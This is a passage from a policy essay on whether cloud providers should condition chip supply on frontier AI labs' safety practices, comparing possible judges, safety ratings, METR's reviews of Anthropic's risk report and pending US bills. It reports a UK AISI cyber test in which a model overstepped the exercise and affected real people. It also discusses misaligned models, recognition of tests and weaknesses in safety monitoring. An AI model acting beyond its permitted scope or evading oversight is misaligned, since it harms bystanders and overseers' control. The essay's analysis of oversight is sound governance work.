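The wording of the promise gave OpenAI a lot of leeway. The 20 per cent applied to the computing it had secured by the summer of 2023, so the amount didn't have to grow as the company did. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units then and tripled its total every year. Twenty units would be 20 per cent of the total in the first year, about 7 per cent in the second, 2 per cent in the third and less than 1 per cent in the fourth. If OpenAI meant to spread the 20 units over the four years, the share would be smaller still.

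Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider at the time and could have checked its records to see how many chips OpenAI used, and probably whether OpenAI was using them to train a model or serve users. It could have learned much less from those records about the purpose of an experiment. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways and more useful in others, and Gan points out that legitimate safety research can also advance capability.

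A better contract would give the safety team its own cluster and account, so the provider's billing records showed how many chip-hours the team received. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) suggests that companies publish their quarterly spending on computing for each stage of training, for safety work and for serving users. Outsiders could then check a lab's promise against the published figures. The lab would still decide what to count as safety work, so it could meet its target partly by relabelling experiments it would have run anyway.

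### What a lab loses if one provider holds back

Suppose a provider withholds 20 per cent of a lab's total capacity, and the lab replaces 70 per cent of that elsewhere. The net cut is

20% × (1 − 0.7) = 6%

By the delay formula, a 6 per cent cut sets the lab back ln(1/0.94) / ln 5 = 0.038 years, or two weeks, if the computing used for frontier training grows fivefold a year.

That is a weak threat. If the safety testing the provider wants would delay each model by a month, a lab that cared only about speed would refuse and accept the cut. It would probably pay more for replacement chips, but the large labs have shown they will pay a lot to avoid running short. Even this weak threat would require the provider to cut its deliveries drastically. If it supplied 40 per cent of the lab's computing, it would have to halve its deliveries to withhold 20 per cent of the lab's total.

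The result depends mostly on how much the lab can replace. The shares replaced in the table are assumptions.

| Situation | Share replaced | Net cut | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider acts, and others have chips available | 70% | 6% | 2 weeks |
| One provider acts during a severe shortage | 30% | 14% | 5 weeks |
| All the large providers apply the same condition | 10% | 18% | 6 weeks |
| The lab can't replace anything | 0% | 20% | 7 weeks |

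Coordination changes the result when the providers taking part control most of the chips the lab could otherwise rent and all hold back at the same time. If Amazon and Google agreed on a condition but Microsoft or SpaceX had a data centre available, the lab might lose very little. In a severe shortage, one provider acting alone has almost as much effect as all of them together, because the others have nothing to offer.

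If competing providers agreed among themselves to refuse a customer, competition law might treat that as an illegal boycott. A shared condition would be legally safer if a government set it. But Heim and colleagues warn that developers could move their work to the countries with the weakest oversight.

A lab's options also change over time. Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, as Forlini reports, which should eventually make it less dependent on any one cloud. For now it is more exposed, because either side can end the SpaceX contracts before the longer-term capacity meant to replace them arrives (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026). A supplier that wanted to impose a condition on Anthropic would have more influence in 2027 than in 2030.

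The calculation leaves out who gets the withheld chips. In a shortage, the provider will rent them to the next customer in the queue. If that customer is a bank, less computing goes into frontier AI, but if it is a lab with worse safety practices, the same amount of frontier development continues with less care. A provider that wants to reduce risk therefore has to consider who gets the chips next as well as who loses them.

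### The case for using the providers' leverage

A supplier of chips can act before a dangerous model exists. Once a lab has trained a model, someone can steal or copy it, and a regulator can't undo that. Refusing the lab a training cluster prevents this, at least for a while. In a shortage, a lab that needs more chips than it planned for is also likely to accept conditions that it would normally reject. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that the company had planned for tenfold growth but that revenue and use had grown at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, according to Axios.

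Providers have already given up much of this leverage by promising capacity well into the 2030s without any published safety conditions, and they can't add conditions to those contracts without the labs' consent. But fast-growing labs keep needing more capacity. Anthropic signed or amended several agreements with SpaceX alone between May and October 2026, and SpaceX could have asked for conditions each time.

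The small number of companies involved also helps. If Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a handful of smaller providers adopted the same minimum standard, it would reach nearly every independent American lab. A government checking compliance would have to deal only with those providers. The standard would be much less useful against companies that own their data centres, such as Meta and SpaceX, unless it also applied to the chips they use themselves.

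Providers can also move faster than courts or legislatures. Microsoft acted seven weeks after the first report about Unit 8200, and Amazon gave Parler about a day, while the Google Shopping case took 14 years. A frontier lab can train and release several models while legislators debate a bill. But a provider that acts within a day has little time to hear the customer's side. Heim and colleagues recommend separating the job of detecting violations from the decision to punish them, which would slow providers down but should reduce mistakes.

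A further argument is that the way providers allocate chips is already not neutral. In a shortage they have to turn some customers away, and they choose by contract length, expected profit and their own strategic plans. However, a safety criterion would give them another reason to refuse a customer, and one that is easier to justify publicly than profit.

### The case against, and some replies

Safety requirements would be hardest on newcomers. A safety programme that costs $20 million a year is 0.2 per cent of a $10 billion computing bill and 20 per cent of a $100 million one. Small developers already struggle to get chips because they can't sign long contracts, and a record of safe behaviour takes years to build. The usual answer is to exempt small developers. Sastry and colleagues would leave small-scale computing out of any controls, and Heim and colleagues would apply their rules only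 to companies working at the frontier. An exemption largely solves the problem if providers set a minimum standard, but it doesn't help much if they use safety ratings to decide who gets chips first, because an exempt lab would still wait behind labs with good ratings.

Labs would also try to look safe with as little effort as possible. They might publish long policies, relabel ordinary research as safety work, or divide a large training job among several clouds so that no provider sees all of it. Providers could make this harder by asking for things an outsider can observe, such as access for independent testers or prompt reports of serious incidents. It is also unclear whether any existing rating is reliable enough to use for allocating chips.

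Cutting a lab's capacity could reduce its safety research. At Google, work without a guaranteed allocation loses chips first when supply is short, and OpenAI's safety team complained of the same problem. A lab that lost 6 per cent of its computing might cut safety experiments to protect its next flagship model and its paying customers. If those experiments used 5 per cent of the lab's computing, as in Gan's scenario, they could disappear. A provider could guard against this by combining any penalty with a protected share of computing for safety work.

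A more basic objection concerns who should have this power. Sastry and colleagues write that society rarely gives even public officials control over the pace of a whole technical field. Officials at least answer to voters and courts. Musk called Anthropic evil, then decided three months later, after meeting some of its staff, that it was acceptable, and he owed nobody an explanation for either opinion. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud, told Roytburg that whoever controls the data centre now controls how people use AI.

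One reply is that providers have this power whether or not they use it for safety, so published criteria would limit their discretion. That is a reasonable argument for a short list of requirements that applies to every large customer, if providers must explain refusals and customers can appeal. It is much less convincing for a private ranking that a provider can change from one deal to the next.

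Providers could also use safety as a pretext for helping their partners or their own products. Amazon would gain if a safety rating favoured Anthropic, and Google would gain if it favoured Gemini. Outsiders could not tell whether a provider had refused a lab chips because the lab was dangerous or because it competed with the provider. Parler made a similar accusation against Amazon, arguing that AWS was protecting Twitter.

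In the United States, a provider rarely needs a pretext to refuse a customer, because it may generally do so for its own commercial reasons. Pretexts are a greater danger where a refusal would otherwise look bad to regulators or other customers. An outside assessor would help, as long as the provider didn't choose or pay it.

A stronger safeguard would be to apply the same rule to the provider's own lab. Heim and colleagues argue that a company shouldn't be able to escape oversight by calling its use of chips internal. Under such a rule, Google would have to withhold TPUs from DeepMind if Gemini failed a test that Claude had passed. Sundar Pichai calls computing for Google's frontier models non-negotiable, and outside labs would have little reason to trust Google's judgement of their safety unless he gave up that guarantee.

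## Assessments of safety practice: who could judge

A provider that wanted to give safer labs more chips would need someone to judge which labs are safer. The judge would need a written standard before making any decision, so that labs know how to keep their place in the queue. The standard would have to specify whether the judge is rating risk or practice, because a careless lab with a weak model may be less dangerous today than a careful lab with a strong one.

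The judge would also need to see evidence that labs keep private, such as incident records and unreleased models. It would have to be independent of the lab, the provider and their competitors, and to work quickly, because a fast-growing lab may sign several computing agreements in a year. A lab would need to be able to appeal before the provider rents the chips to someone else, since a customer with a three-year contract won't give them back.

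The table compares six possible judges at the end of 2026.

| Judge | Standard | Access to evidence | Independence | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider | Its own contract terms | Billing and usage records | Weak | Days | Courts, if the contract allows |
| The labs jointly | Due in January 2027 | Poor, because they are rivals | Weak | Unknown | None announced |
| Independent evaluators | Their own methods | Good at some labs, with consent | Partial | Months | Informal |
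| Auditors and insurers | Not yet settled | Whatever the lab's contract allows | The lab pays them | Unknown | Informal |
| National institutes | Their own tests | Models, mostly by agreement | Good from companies, weaker from governments | Weeks to months | Informal |
| A regulator | Set under a law | By legal order | Good from companies, weaker from governments | Slow to start | Usually courts |

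### Cloud providers judging their customers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing to Anthropic, have invested in it and compete with it. Google gains from judging Anthropic's safety practice leniently because it owns shares in the company, and from judging it harshly because it develops Gemini. It has no stake in OpenAI, so it has only the reason to judge OpenAI harshly. Amazon and Microsoft have invested in both labs and compete with both.

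The made-up figures in the one-chip model illustrate the size of the conflict. Suppose a bad safety verdict moves a chip from a lab to a bank that pays the same margin. If the lab is an unconnected rival, the provider gains 5 because it avoids the harm to its own products. If the provider owns 14 per cent of the lab, it avoids the same harm but its shares lose 8.4 in value, leaving it 3.4 worse off. The provider would therefore have a reason to judge the rival unsafe and the lab it partly owns safe, even if their safety practices were identical.

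Fear of losing rent would do little to restrain the cloud provider in a shortage. The provider is better suited to checking facts, such as whether a lab has hired an auditor or how many chip-hours a separate safety cluster has used.

### Labs, auditors and insurers

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a safety accord with President Trump that relies on internal controls and independent audits. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign it. Duball describes the accord as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

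Under a timetable that a White House task force and the six companies agreed on in early December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor its models and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. There is no penalty for missing the deadline, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Standards for the controls and reviews by company boards follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies may therefore hire auditors before settling what the auditors should check.

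Labs could reasonably write a common standard, but they would be poor judges of one another, because each would gain if a rival lost chips and none wants to show rivals its research. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

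In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects more generally to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. He grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but even a sincere judge would have a conflict of interest if he also led the market.

An outside auditor solves part of this, because a lab can show an auditor evidence that it would never show a competitor. But the lab chooses and pays the auditor. A supply contract could give the provider a say in the choice, though that would bring back the provider's conflict of interest. A better arrangement would be for the two sides to name an auditor whom neither can dismiss during the contract.

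Insurers have a reason to look closely because their own money is at risk, but their losses stop at the policy limit. Suppose an insurer covers up to $1 billion of damage, and each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that causes $500 billion. The insurer's expected annual loss is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the total expected loss of $500 million. Its premium would reflect only that share, so insurance is a better guide to ordinary accidents than to catastrophes.

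### Independent evaluators

METR has had unusually good access to Anthropic since October 2026. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff have company computers and desks and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still redact confidential information, as it did in the study of its research speed.

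In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts lab staff. He writes that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

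METR has published findings that were unwelcome to Anthropic, so these ties haven't reduced it to simply endorsing the company. But no lab currently loses chips because of a METR report. If a lab could lose a cluster worth billions of dollars over one bad report, it would put much more pressure on METR, and its ability to end METR's access would matter more.

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR also ran a pilot on the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This is close to what a provider would need to compare labs, since one organisation looked at the same risk in all four over the same weeks. SpaceXAI did not take part, and a provider can't use a voluntary scheme to judge a lab that stays away unless the contract treats that as a failure.

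There is also a model for appeals. METR (2026) revised its review of Anthropic's February risk report in light of changes Anthropic planned to make. It published both versions, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what the lab's reply had changed. But METR was reviewing its own first opinion, and a lab that stood to lose chips would want someone else to decide its appeal.

### National institutes

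The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has shown that a government body will publish bad news about a leading lab. In August 2026 it reported on tests of Claude Mythos 5's hacking abilities. The model was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but in nine of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

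Anyone judging this result would have to decide how much of it reflects the model and how much the set-up. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice then but no longer is, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses on general-release models were off. Anthropic gave its own account in its post, and AISI published a separate investigation the same day. A lab facing the loss of a cluster would dispute such details, so a judge would need a procedure for hearing both sides.

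The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Congress has not yet given it a permanent legal basis. A draft law from earlier in 2026 would have provided one and let the commerce secretary appoint the director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Such a director would be independent of the labs but not of the administration. A lab might worry about that because the Pentagon tried to cut Anthropic off from its suppliers.

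The other weakness is capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to test models before release will work only as well as CAISI can keep up with releases. It adds that with roughly five frontier labs, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. METR has six people at Anthropic. To match that at five labs, CAISI would need 30 evaluators with rare skills, plus enough computing to run their tests.

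### How far published ratings agree

A provider could use an existing rating instead of judging labs itself. The most detailed is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathers evidence on nine companies, and a panel of outside experts grades them in six areas. These are the panel's grades for the five American labs.

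| Area | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

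eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports overall scores of 2.66 out of 4.3 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, but cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs. If the six graded areas count equally, Anthropic would have to drop by more than two letter grades in one area to lose first place. A drop of a little over one and a half letter grades in one area would bring OpenAI down to DeepMind's level.

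The ranking is fairly robust to small errors, but it depends on what a provider wants to know. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same grades in risk assessment and existential safety, the two areas most closely related to catastrophe. Anthropic leads because of its grades in the other four areas, which include information sharing. Information sharing is valuable in itself, but these grades give a provider worried mainly about a disaster little reason to serve one of the two labs first.

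Companies' positions in the index can also change quickly. The Future of Life Institute reports that since the previous edition, Meta has risen from sixth to fourth and xAI, now SpaceXAI, has fallen from fourth to seventh. The index ranks Anthropic first and gives a failing grade to SpaceXAI, whose owner claimed a right to judge Anthropic.

Other ratings differ more in the middle than at the top and bottom. In July 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, gave Anthropic 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22 and Google DeepMind 20. The Future of Life Institute's index that month also put Anthropic and OpenAI first and second, but placed DeepMind well ahead of Meta. A provider that used SaferAI's ratings to order its queue would have put Meta ahead of DeepMind because of a two-point difference.

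Some ratings measure disclosure rather than safety practice. In the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, IBM scored 95 out of 100 and xAI 14. IBM does not compete to build the most capable models, so its score is little evidence of how it would handle a dangerous model.

One yes-or-no test is whether a company has signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories promise to assess and reduce severe risks and to report to the European Commission's AI Office. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the French company Mistral signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Yet the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index ranks Meta above xAI and puts Mistral last, so signing evidently does not predict a good grade. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law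 against these companies since August 2026, but it does not appear to have published scores for each signatory's compliance.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that governments increasingly agree that labs should publish safety frameworks and follow them. A provider can easily check whether a lab has published one, but the lab can rewrite it later. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a reply in which Amodei defends Anthropic's changes as necessary for flexibility. A supply contract would have to name the version that the lab must follow, or the lab could lower its standard and still keep its chips.

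These ratings could support a minimum standard that excludes the worst performers. They are not a sound basis for choosing which leading lab gets a cluster first, because ratings in the middle are too unstable and those at the top are too close on the gravest risks.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Ratings rely heavily on what companies choose to publish. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic is the best test of how much that matters, because METR could compare a public document with the fuller, unpublished version.

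In August Anthropic published a 186-page report on catastrophic risks from its models, covering misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons (*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment affecting all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring would probably stop much of the harm misaligned models might attempt. It also lists ways this could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

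Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but for a different reason. They relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

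That verdict is weak evidence about the risk from Anthropic's next model. A misaligned model can cause a catastrophe only if it is capable of causing one, it is inclined to do so, and the safeguards fail. Suppose the chances of these are 1, 20 and 50 per cent, which multiply to a risk of 0.1 per cent. If the next model is far more capable and the first figure rises to 50 per cent, the risk becomes 5 per cent, even though the lab's practices are just as good as before. A provider that rewarded low risk would also favour careless labs if their models were weak.

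METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who graded the monitoring from the published report would have rated it too highly, with no way of knowing.

METR called even this review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. METR had agreed to these terms before it got its wider access.

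METR's next review covered the report's section on automated research and used more private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). The public report had said that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the true figure was above two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate for that indicator but gave readers little idea of how close to two the figure was.

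That second review appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it covered. This may be fast enough for a contract renewal that both sides expect, but it is too slow for a lab that needs another cluster next month, especially if the lab has trained a stronger model in the meantime.

The gap between public and private evidence would matter less if every lab's documents were equally flattering, because the labs' ranking would stay the same, but nobody outside the labs knows whether they are. Anthropic is unusual because it wrote a long report and let METR criticise it, so a provider that marked it down for METR's findings would encourage other labs to write less. Under a fairer contract, the provider would ask every lab to give evaluators similar access and would count a refusal against the lab. Until then, a ranking based on public documents partly measures how labs write about themselves.

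### Bills that would create a public judge

Only a government can force an unwilling lab to show its evidence. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators inside labs. Under it, the government could block risky training, and a lab would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

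David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026), meaning that leading firms shape their industry's rules to suit themselves. Anthropic's earlier lobbying gives the charge some support. In October, Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress and arguably worse than existing law at stopping a dangerous release. He thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

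The waiting period in the November plan is harder to explain that way. At ninety days, it is about as long as the delay that the computing formula gave for Anthropic's smaller stock of chips at the end of 2025. If the rule applied only to the strongest models, the leader would have to wait first while its rivals caught up. If every lab had to wait equally long, the leader would keep its lead and have less to fear from a sudden challenger. Whether the plan favours Anthropic depends on details that Amodei has only sketched.

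Congress has three main bills to consider. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, announced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). It would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, and would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally signed on to it.

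*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the House. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. FRONTIER and MONITOR would leave testing to independent organisations. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards, while MONITOR would require labs to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the labs and test models against government standards, even before the labs used them internally.

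These proposals deal with training, internal use and release, and none would tell a cloud provider how to divide its chips. The SAFE AI Act comes closest, because the regulator could limit "inputs to the development of frontier models", and computing power is the most obvious input. The regulator could presumably cap how much computing power a lab uses for training. Such a cap could apply to Google's own lab as well as its customers, which would remove one of the provider's conflicts of interest. But if a cap freed 100,000 accelerators, the provider would still choose who got them next.

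A public regulator could nevertheless make safety conditions easier to write. A provider and a lab could agree in their contract that the provider will not deliver a new training cluster while a regulator's order to halt the lab's training is in force. The provider would then apply the regulator's judgment instead of its own, and the lab could contest the order through any appeal the law allowed.

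Timing limits how much this could affect today's shortage. The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers, which would let the commerce secretary halt models, would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, those measures would apply from July 2028. AWS has already sold much of its capacity into 2028, so labs and providers will have signed many contracts before the regulator can examine anyone's safety practices.
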